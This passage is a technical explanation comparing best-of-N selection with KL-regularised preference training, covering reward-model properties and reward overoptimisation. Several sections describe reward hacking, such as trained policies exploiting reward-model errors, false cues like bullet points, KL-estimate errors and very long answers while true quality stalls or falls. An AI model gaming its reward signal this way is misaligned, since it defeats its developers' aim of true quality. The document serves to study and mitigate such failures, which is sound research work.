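Best-of-N has $(N-1)\log u$ in the exponent, whereas this policy has $cu$. Near the top of the ranking, where nearly all winners come from when $N$ is large, $\log u$ is almost equal to $u - 1$. The two exponents therefore differ there by little more than a constant, which the normalisation removes.

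Gui and colleagues report that best-of-N's win rate is never more than one percentage point below the optimum, with the largest gap at $N=2$. Their formulas give 67.6% for the optimum and 66.7% for best-of-2 at the same KL divergence. At $N=4$ the figures are 80.4% and 80.0%, and at $N=64$ the gap is about two in a million. No method of preference training could achieve a noticeably higher win rate without a larger KL divergence from the base policy.

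The result assumes that scores are continuous with no ties, that the reward used for selection also determines the winner, and that the opponent is the base policy. The first assumption seems to matter least, because Beirami and colleagues plotted the trade-off for small sets of discrete answers and found the two curves "strikingly close". The three-answer example is consistent with this. The table compares policies that all have a KL divergence of 0.560 nats from the base policy.

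| Policy | A | B | C | Mean reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.590 | 1.528 | 0.7726 |
| Tilted policy ($\beta \approx 0.72$) | 0.102 | 0.245 | 0.653 | 1.550 | 0.7721 |
| Optimum for win rate | 0.079 | 0.297 | 0.623 | 1.544 | 0.7741 |

Best-of-4 gives the worst answer least often, as we would expect from the log-quantile reward, but it also gives the best answer least often. The tilted policy has a slightly higher mean reward than best-of-4 and a very slightly lower win rate.

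### How close it comes on mean reward

The tilted policy has the highest possible mean reward at a given KL divergence, and best-of-N is not generally guaranteed to come close. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives a counterexample with three answers of probability 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 reaches a mean reward of 0.239, while the tilted policy with the same KL divergence reaches 0.318, so best-of-4 achieves only two-thirds of the possible gain. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the rewards, so it cannot take into account that the rare third answer has five times the reward of the second. In the paper's plot, best-of-N comes close to the optimal curve only at around 50 draws.

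In the continuous case, best-of-N and the tilted policy are identical when the reward is a rescaled log-quantile, $\hat r = b + s\log u$, and $\beta = s/(N-1)$. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that the reward must have this form for the two to match. The scores must therefore have a ceiling $b$, and the distance below it must follow an exponential distribution, with many answers close to the best and a long tail of poor ones. Gaussian scores have no ceiling, which is why best-of-N achieved only 91% to 94% of the possible gain in the previous section.

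With a finite set of answers, a plain log-quantile reward leaves out the correction for repeated draws, so the best-of-N policy no longer exactly matches the optimum of preference training, but the difference can be very small. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that for $d$ equally likely answers with rewards of this shape, the KL divergence between the two policies shrinks as $1/d^2$.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, had proved that the two methods converge for long answers. The proof makes the strong assumptions that tokens are drawn independently from the same distribution and that an answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. The number of sampled answers grows exponentially with the answer length $m$, as $N = e^{m\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the KL budget per token. As $m$ grows, the mean reward per token of best-of-N approaches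 that of the tilted policy, and the KL divergence between the two, divided by $m$, goes to zero.

The theorem can be explained through token frequencies, since the reward in this setting depends only on them. An answer whose frequencies differ from the base policy's by $\delta$ nats per token has probability roughly $e^{-m\delta}$, so $e^{m\delta}$ draws should include some answers that far from the base policy but hardly any farther. The tilted policy's frequencies score highest within that range, so the winner's frequencies end up close to them.

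Yang and colleagues use a lemma, which holds without these assumptions, to show that policies close in reward are also close in KL divergence. If a policy stays within the KL budget and its mean reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible within that budget, then its KL divergence from the tilted policy is at most $\epsilon/\beta$. In the three-answer example, best-of-4 falls short by 0.022 reward points, and dividing by $\beta = 0.72$ gives a bound of 0.031 nats. An identity that Mroueh uses shows that this is also the exact divergence, because best-of-4 and the tilted policy have the same KL divergence from the base policy.

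Real language models do not draw tokens independently, so Balasundaram and Rameshwar let each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones and define the reward as a sum over neighbouring contexts. Best-of-N still needs exponentially many draws. At a divergence of 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer would need $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, draws. The theorem also allows the total divergence between the two policies to grow with length, as long as it grows more slowly than length.

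A numerical check by Yang and colleagues gives better evidence for ordinary sample sizes. They generated base policies and rewards at random. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the KL divergence between best-of-N and the tilted policy stayed below 0.01 nats for every $N$ up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. Random rewards rarely produce the situation in the counterexample above, where one rare answer is far better than everything else, but some real prompts do, such as a hard problem that the base policy seldom solves.

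### Soft best-of-N

A small change to the selection step makes sampling approach the tilted policy for any bounded reward. Soft best-of-N draws and scores $N$ answers as usual, but then picks one of them at random, with probabilities

$$P(\text{return } y_i) = \frac{e^{\hat r(y_i)/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^N e^{\hat r(y_j)/\lambda}}$$

The temperature $\lambda$ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the first section's scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 give probabilities of 63%, 9%, 23% and 5%. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the procedure approaches ordinary best-of-N, which always picks the highest-scoring answer. As $\lambda$ grows, the choice approaches uniform, which amounts to returning an ordinary sample.

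As the number of draws grows, the average of $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$ over the candidates approaches its mean under the base policy, $Z$. The probability of returning $y$ then approaches $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}/Z$. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) prove this for bounded rewards in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*. When the temperature $\lambda$ equals the $\beta$ of preference training, this limit is the tilted policy.

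At small $N$, soft best-of-$N$ stays closer to the base policy than its limit, the tilted policy, does. In the three-answer example with $\lambda = 0.72$, soft best-of-4 returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.200, 0.341 and 0.459. Its mean reward is 1.26, against 1.55 for the tilted policy, and its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.24 nats instead of 0.56. Ordinary best-of-4 gets much more reward from the same four draws. The soft version allows finer control because $\lambda$ can take any value, while $N$ can only change in whole steps.

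*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the remaining distance to the tilted policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{N,\lambda}\big) \le \log\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{CV}^2}{N}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{N,\lambda}$ is the soft best-of-N policy, and CV is the standard deviation of $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$ under the base policy divided by its mean. In the example, the bound is 0.29 nats at $N=4$ and the true value is 0.08. The relative shortfall in mean reward also shrinks at least as fast as $1/N$. The distance and the shortfall both shrink more slowly at low temperatures, because a few high-scoring answers then have most of the weight and the sampler can select them only if it draws them. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees a distance of at most $\epsilon$ when $\lambda$ is at least $1/\log(1+4N\epsilon)$. With 64 draws and a tolerance of 0.1 nats, a temperature of about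 0.3 or higher is enough.

The paper says that the $1/N$ rate for the KL divergence cannot be improved in general, but a direct calculation contradicts this. For two equally likely answers whose weights $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$ are 1 and 3, the divergence is 0.0354 at $N=2$, 0.0077 at $N=4$ and 0.0017 at $N=8$, so it falls by a factor of more than four each time $N$ doubles. With a finite set of answers, each probability has a relative error of order $1/N$, and the KL divergence grows with the square of small errors, so the rate is about $1/N^2$. The paper's upper bound is still valid, but it is loose.

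A developer may care more about the soft policy's divergence from the base policy. An earlier bound on this divergence, by Aminian and colleagues, depends only on $N$, the temperature and the range of the rewards. In the three-answer example with $N=4$, that bound is 1.21 nats, five times the true divergence. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that, for any $N$, the divergence is at most that of the tilted policy at the same temperature.

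They also give an estimate that needs only the selection probabilities $w_i$ of the candidates:

$$\hat D_N = \log N + \sum_{i=1}^N w_i \log w_i$$

The estimate is 0.39 nats for the four scores above. Its average over many batches is an upper bound on how far soft best-of-N has moved, and it exceeds the tilted policy's divergence by less than $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. A numerical search suggests that the maximum excess is closer to 0.15 nats. Phan and colleagues tested the estimate on a set of eight possible outputs, which is small enough to compute every divergence exactly. The estimate followed the true value closely, whether the high rewards went to common outputs or rare ones.

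The same reweighting lets researchers study the optimum of preference training without doing any training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws 8,192 answers to each prompt, weights them by their exponentiated scores, and computes the average gold reward and the KL divergence on that pool. It describes the procedure as an idealised form of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. A pool of this size cannot represent a divergence above $\log 8192$ (about 9 nats), and it contains only answers the base policy already gives.

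### What a trained model adds to the comparison

All of these results compare best-of-N with the optimum of preference training, but there are signs that PPO and other gradient methods often don't reach that optimum. Yang and colleagues note that best-of-N frequently achieves a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than policies trained by reinforcement learning. The tilted policy is by definition at least as good as best-of-N, so those trained policies must fall short of their own optimum. One source of difficulty is the KL penalty. Gui and colleagues note that training has to estimate the divergence from a limited number of samples, and an optimiser can exploit errors in the estimate. Best-of-N needs no estimate because the choice of $N$ fixes its divergence.

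The derivation also treats every prompt separately and allows any distribution over answers, while a neural network uses one set of weights for all prompts. A trained model could match the tilted policy exactly on its training prompts and still be far from it on others. The derivation does not cover how often this happens.

DPO has the same optimum in theory. Its loss comes from solving the tilted policy's formula for the reward. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the comparisons cover all the answers, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is the tilted policy for the true reward. Real datasets contain a fixed and limited set of pairs, and the loss constrains only the answers in them. Suppose the comparisons in the three-answer example involve only A and B. The tilted policy gives A and B in a ratio of about 0.42 to 1. A policy that gives A 28% of the time, B 67% and C 5% has the same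 ratio, so it has the same loss, but its mean reward is 0.77, compared with 1.55 for the tilted policy.

Something similar happens in practice. Gui and colleagues found that contrastive methods such as DPO can lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer, as long as the rejected one falls further. In their experiments, the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and summarisation data, and the DPO models that matched the win rates of their own best-of-N-based method nearly doubled the average answer length. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect this change well.

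A policy that is optimal for the reward model's score is not necessarily better by the true reward. Suppose the reward model gives C a score of 2, but C's true reward is 0. The base policy's mean true reward is then 0.30. Best-of-4 raises it to 0.35 and the tilted policy lowers it to 0.25, although the two are equally far from the base policy and have almost the same mean score. If the reward model overrated B instead, the tilted policy would have the higher mean true reward, 1.31 against 1.18 for best-of-4. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal for the true win rate when the reward model ranks most pairs of typical answers correctly, but even then too large an $N$ can lead to reward hacking.

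## What selection and training each need from a reward model

A reward model can work well for selection but poorly for training. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, and the order near the top matters most because only the highest-scoring answer is kept. Training also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, and it changes the answers that the reward model scores.

### The order of the scores and the gaps between them

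Suppose we divide every score in the three-answer example by 100, so that A, B and C score 0, 0.01 and 0.02. The order stays the same, so best-of-4 still returns C 59% of the time and A 6%. But the tilted policy at $\beta = 0.72$, which gave C 65% of the time, now gives A, B and C 49.5%, 30.1% and 20.4% of the time, almost exactly as the base policy does. Choosing C over A now gains only 0.02 points, too little to justify much KL divergence.

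Dividing $\beta$ by 100 as well would restore the original tilted policy, so a uniform change of scale is easy to correct. Real reward models are harder to correct because the spread of their scores differs from prompt to prompt, so no single $\beta$ suits every prompt.

GRPO's normalisation largely fixes this, since 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 give the same training signal as 0.007, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.002. However, it keeps the relative sizes of the gaps within a group. If another reward model ranks these four answers in the same order but scores them 0.51, 0.49, 0.50 and 0, the normalised values are +0.62, +0.53, +0.58 and −1.73. Training then pushes the model away from the worst answer but barely distinguishes between the other three, while best-of-4 still returns the best one.

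Normalisation also amplifies noise in the same way as small real differences. If four answers are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, GRPO enlarges those differences until they count as much as real ones on another prompt. Best-of-N would return one of the four at random, which wastes computation but doesn't make the answer worse.

### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

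In the simplest mathematical setting, each answer has its own adjustable weight, and a softmax turns the weights into probabilities. Without a KL penalty, gradient ascent on the expected score changes the weight of answer $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score. If all the answers that the policy is likely to give have nearly the same score, every one of these rates is close to zero. Dividing the scores by 100 makes training in this setting take 100 times as long.

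Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a more general result for language models that produce their token probabilities through a softmax. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

$$\text{constant} \times \Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\,\hat r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

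The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's score. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are also small, so training can't start slowly and then quickly accelerate. The formula does not include accuracy, so a reward model could rank every answer correctly and still make training extremely slow by giving nearly equal scores to all the likely answers. Training with a much less accurate reward model could be faster if that model gave a high score to one good answer and low scores to everything else.

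To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each sampled answer with the average of the others. A public reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences and made a sixth by compressing the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. On a common scale, the sixth model's scores had a variance of 0.111, and it ranked every pair of the policy's own answers correctly. The other five had variances between 0.314 and 0.630 but ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs correctly.

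The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the five worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to illustrate the point, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with the gain. High variance mainly makes the true reward rise faster. With longer training on a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, and accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence.

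For best-of-N, the same researchers prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because it ranks any set of candidates in the same order as the true reward and so always picks the best one. Their compressed model would therefore be an ideal selector, although it was a poor choice for training.

Some errors can even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) covers a case where the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the base policy gives the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30%, then by the formula above, the mediocre answer's weight initially grows about 26 times as fast as the best answer's, because the policy gives it more often. The policy can then concentrate on the mediocre answer and stall there. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily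 long if the best answer is rare enough, and that a reward model avoids the delay if it wrongly gives the mediocre answer the lowest score.

That error would ruin selection. With correct scores, best-of-8 in this example usually returns the mediocre answer, and its mean true reward is 0.72. With the error, the scores don't distinguish that answer from the bad ones, and the mean falls to −0.34.

### What benchmarks predict

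Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones, and tested whether its scores predict results in use. To test selection, the team drew 16 answers to each question from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on example answers, and used each of 113 reward models to pick one. Benchmark scores predicted how well selection worked. They had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The team avoided using a stronger model to generate the answers because better models gave so many correct ones that the choice mattered less.

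The same team also trained the Tulu model by PPO with 17 of the reward models. The table shows five of them. Its last two columns average different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

| Reward model's starting model | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
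| Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, with preferences reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model in the first row was the best selector of the 17, but training with it barely improved the policy. The one in the fourth row was a much weaker selector, but training with it improved the policy far more. When the three very low-scoring models are excluded, the correlation between the selection and training results in the published figures is about −0.5.

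Malik and colleagues attribute the poor PPO results to reward models that came from a different model family than the policy or were trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. When both the family and the prompts matched, PPO results stayed between 59.5 and 60.7, while the reward models' benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69. The Llama-based reward models also came from a different family than the Tulu model that wrote the candidates for selection, yet they selected very well. The family mismatch therefore seems to cause harm during training, though the experiment does not show how.

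Two studies from 2026 also found that accuracy predicts training results poorly. In one, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The correlation usually improved when they ignored errors where the worse answer still scored below the policy's average, since training would not reinforce such an answer.

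Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Their accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 88.5% and 87.9%. The team used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but performance on other tests collapsed for the policy trained with the first reward model and kept improving for the one trained with the second. The first reward model had given unsound reasons for 37% of its correct choices, compared with 20% for the second. Across all the reward models in the study, accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.38 with the trained policy's performance, which rose to 0.92 when the team counted only correct choices with sound reasons. This is promising, but the study included few reward models, and the team had trained some of them specifically to give sound reasons.

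The contrast between selection and training does not hold in every case. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models capture individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. Both correlations are weak, and the one for training is slightly higher.

### How training moves away from familiar answers

Best-of-N draws only from the base policy, so it can make an answer at most $N$ times as likely as it is under that policy. If the reward model badly overrates a kind of answer that the base policy gives once in 10,000 samples, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in 10,000. The tilted policy has no such limit. At $\beta = 0.05$, overrating an answer by one point multiplies its weight by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, before normalisation.

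PPO and GRPO can approach that outcome gradually. Once an overrated kind of answer becomes more common, later batches contain more of it, and later updates reinforce it further. Unless the developer retrains the reward model, it still reflects comparisons between answers from earlier policies. The change from those answers to the ones it now scores is called distribution shift.

A reward model may, for example, have learned to score bulleted lists higher because good answers in its training data often used them. This can help it select among ordinary answers. But a policy trained on those scores can learn to add bullets to everything, and then bullets no longer indicate quality. Lai and colleagues suggest that policies exploit this kind of false cue.

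Shift can be a problem even at the start of training. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers. It ranked 76% of pairs of these answers correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the policy it was meant to train. Reward models with this pattern guided training poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. For selection, a developer can measure accuracy once on the base policy's answers and rely on the result, at least for similar prompts. During training, that measurement goes out of date as the policy changes.

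The effect of reward model errors on answers that the initial policy rarely gives depends on how long training lasts. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that this effect is negligible at first, but the guarantee weakens exponentially with training time.

Selection has its own version of the problem when the reward model was trained on data from a different model. Some reward models estimate, after each step of a solution, the chance of reaching the right answer, which depends on the model writing the solution. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that the training labels often come from a strong model. They tested such a reward model on partial solutions to visual mathematics problems that a weaker, 2-billion-parameter model had to complete, and it systematically overestimated the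 chance of success. This could change which candidate is selected only if the overestimate is larger for some candidates than for others.

### Kinds of scorer

A scalar reward model, which outputs only a number, takes little compute to run and can be very good on material that resembles its training data. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on picking the best of four stories, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. General-purpose scalar models succeeded 15% to 50% of the time, and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, succeeded 66% of the time. The paper's own 8-billion-parameter scalar model, trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories, reached 75%.

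A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a rating or a choice. This seems to help with problems that require reasoning. On the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% for the scalar model that led the benchmark overall. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025), which trained both kinds under the same protocol, also found that generative scorers did better in some comparisons.

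The written assessments take computation that could otherwise produce more candidates. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) found that methods using scalar scorers were at least as accurate as generative ones at practical budgets. Generative models also tend to give coarse ratings. When Malik and colleagues asked them to rate answers from 1 to 10, they often gave several of the four answers the same rating. Selection must then choose among the tied answers at random, and a GRPO group in which every answer has the same rating provides no training signal.

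A step-level reward model, or process reward model, scores each step of an answer and combines the scores, for instance by taking the average or the minimum. An exact checker tests the result by running code or comparing the final answer with the known solution. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several scorers on tasks such as online shopping and customer service, in which a language model uses tools over many turns. Each scorer chose among eight attempts. The table gives the average success rate over four benchmarks, in percent.

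| Selector | Attempts by Gemma4-4B | Attempts by Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| WildReward-8B, trained on real conversations | 33.1 | 54.8 |
| ThinkPRM-14B, generative and step-level | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| Progress advantage, step-level | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| Exact checker (pass@8) | 45.4 | 67.5 |

The two trained reward models were hardly better than chance on these tasks. Progress advantage, which needs no reward model, closed about half the gap between random choice and an exact checker. It compares each token's probability under a model trained by reinforcement learning to its probability under an earlier version of that model, $\log \pi(y_t)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)$, much as DPO does for whole answers, so training can supply a scorer for selection. Oh and colleagues chose the rule for combining token scores separately for each task, which favours their method, but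 the method also beat the other scorers when it used a single rule.

Exact checkers are the best selectors where they exist, but few checkers are exact. Tests of code cover only some cases, and a program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem accepts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning.

Even with a reliable checker, a scoring scheme that works well for selection can work less well for training. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on prompts that each imposed two requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. When one requirement was much easier for the model at the start, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that met both could teach it both. There were exceptions, and the two schemes tended to work equally well when the requirements were about equally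 easy. In selection, half points can only help, because an answer that meets both requirements still scores highest, and if there is none, best-of-N returns one that meets a single requirement instead of choosing at random.

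## How gains fade as optimisation against a reward model increases

Every reward model overrates some answers and underrates others. Overrated answers are more likely to be selected, so the winner's score tends to overstate its quality, even if the reward model is right on average. This bias grows with the number of candidates. Preference training has it too, because it also favours the answers that score highest. In mild cases, quality keeps rising but by less than the score, while in severe cases it falls as the score continues to rise, which is called overoptimisation.

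### Why the winning score is usually too high

Suppose ten answers are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of one point. The scores then differ only because of error, and the highest is on average 1.54 points too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

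When the answers do differ in quality, a high score is partly quality and partly luck. In the simplest model, the score is the true reward plus independent noise, $\hat r = r^* + \varepsilon$. Both are Gaussian, with variances $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$, and the noise averages zero. Gao and colleagues prove that an answer with score $s$ then has an average true reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid \hat r = s] = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,(s - \mu)$$

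where $\mu$ is the base policy's mean. If quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores three points above average is really only 1.5 points better than average. Best-of-N therefore raises the true reward by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\; m_N$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard Gaussian draws. With $\sigma = \tau = 1$, the winner of best-of-4 scores 1.46 points above average and is 0.73 points better. The winner of best-of-256 scores 4.00 points above average and is 2.00 points better. A perfect reward model would have gained 1.03 and 2.83 points. Half of every increase in the score is illusory, but the other half is real, so extra draws never make the answer worse on average. The same holds for the tilted policy, whose score and true reward both grow in proportion to the square root of its KL divergence.

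### What makes the true reward fall

Whether an inaccurate reward model causes a decline depends on how large its biggest errors can be and which answers have them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is the same for every answer does not harm selection.

Suppose half of the answers are correct, with a true reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. The reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise with density $p$. A wrong answer needs one more point of noise than a correct one to reach the same score $s$, so the odds that an answer with this score is correct are $p(s-1)/p(s)$. The table gives the resulting probabilities for three kinds of noise, each with a scale of 1.

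| Score | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise | Student-t noise (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Under Gaussian noise, each further point of error is much rarer than the one before, so a very high score is strong evidence of a correct answer. Under Laplace noise, errors become rarer by the same factor with every point, so the evidence stops getting stronger as the score rises. Student-t noise has such heavy tails that an error of 100 points is almost as likely as one of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of whether the answer is correct.

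*Whether or Where?* proves the general result for true rewards with an upper limit: as $N$ grows, best-of-N approaches the best possible true reward under Gaussian noise, a plateau under Laplace noise and the base policy's mean under heavy-tailed noise. The paper's simulations, which used up to 512 draws, are consistent with this. The true reward never fell under Gaussian noise, and it rose and then fell under Student-t noise with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom it was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually fall. A closer correlation between score and true reward delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

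Errors with light tails can also cause a decline if they are larger for bad answers. Suppose that 99% of answers are ordinary, with true rewards that follow a standard Gaussian and scores that match them exactly. The other 1% are unusual answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. Their true reward is −1, and their scores vary around −1 with a standard deviation of 3.

| Answers that score above | Share that are unusual | Mean true reward |
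|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 41% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 94% | −0.7 |

A score above 4 comes up about once in 2,000 draws, so best-of-16 would work well with this reward model, but best-of-10,000 would do worse than a single draw. *Whether or Where?* proves that when Gaussian errors vary in size with answer quality, best-of-N ends up, as N grows, returning answers of whatever quality has the noisiest scores. In four of six simulations where worse answers had noisier scores, the true reward rose and then fell. In one failing case, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

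*Chasing the Tail* (2025) presents a related calculation in which the reward model ranks a small group of answers in reverse order. If these are the very best answers, the win rate looks acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapses as the divergence grows. The paper concludes that ranking the good answers accurately is enough to guide training, though training can still be slow if those answers' scores are too close together, as the previous section showed.

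As $N$ grows, the average true reward of the answer that best-of-N selects can change direction more than once. *Whether or Where?* proves that this curve has no more turns than the curve of average true reward against score quantile. Khalaf and colleagues list only four possible shapes (a steady rise, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and a steady fall) and state a theorem that allows at most one turn, whatever the true reward looks like. A small example contradicts the theorem. Suppose the true reward averages 0 among the lowest-scoring 30% of answers, 1 among the next 50%, 0.5 from there up to the top 0.1%, and 1.5 in the top 0.1%. Best-of-N then averages 0.60 with one draw, 0.73 with two, 0.53 with 20 and 1.13 with 1,000. A developer who sees the true reward fall at moderate $N$ therefore cannot assume that it will keep falling.

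### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty in preference training may give no protection against reward-model errors if those errors have heavy tails. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The argument relies on rare answers with enormous scores. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. The base policy then scores above 1,000 once in a billion draws. If a new policy gives such answers once in 1,000 draws and otherwise behaves like the base policy, its mean score is about 1.5 points higher, but its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.013 nats. If it instead gives answers that score above one million, once in a million draws, it gains the same 1.5 points with a divergence of only 0.00003 nats. With Gaussian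 scores and a standard deviation of one, a gain of 1.5 points requires a divergence of at least 1.1 nats.

If these enormous scores are errors, the true reward has hardly changed, since at least 99.9% of the answers come from the old policy. The score can therefore rise without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero and the true reward stays near the base policy's level. The tilted policy does not exist here, because its normalising constant, the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, is infinite for every $\beta$. The theorem shows that policies with arbitrarily high scores and near-zero KL divergence exist, but it does not show that PPO would find them. Capping the scores would rule them out.

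Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true reward grow without bound.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined the scores that Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model, gave to 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly Gaussian. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama would almost never write it. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13 nats. This is evidence against heavy tails in that reward model, but it isn't proof, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. Light-tailed scores also don't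 establish whether the errors are independent of quality.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment on overoptimisation. Measuring the true reward over tens of thousands of draws would have required too many human judgements, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model, both with best-of-N and with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

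The gold reward rose at first and later fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two simple curves described its gain over the base policy:

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are positive and differ between the two methods. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls to zero at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the gain peaked at 60 draws, for example, it would reach zero at nearly 700,000 draws. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$.

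The team chose the best-of-N curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws. The curve still fitted when they tested it with up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats. This successful prediction is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. The reinforcement learning curve has less support, and it cannot be right near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the true reward peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a better level than the 1.2-billion one, so it gained less, and its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

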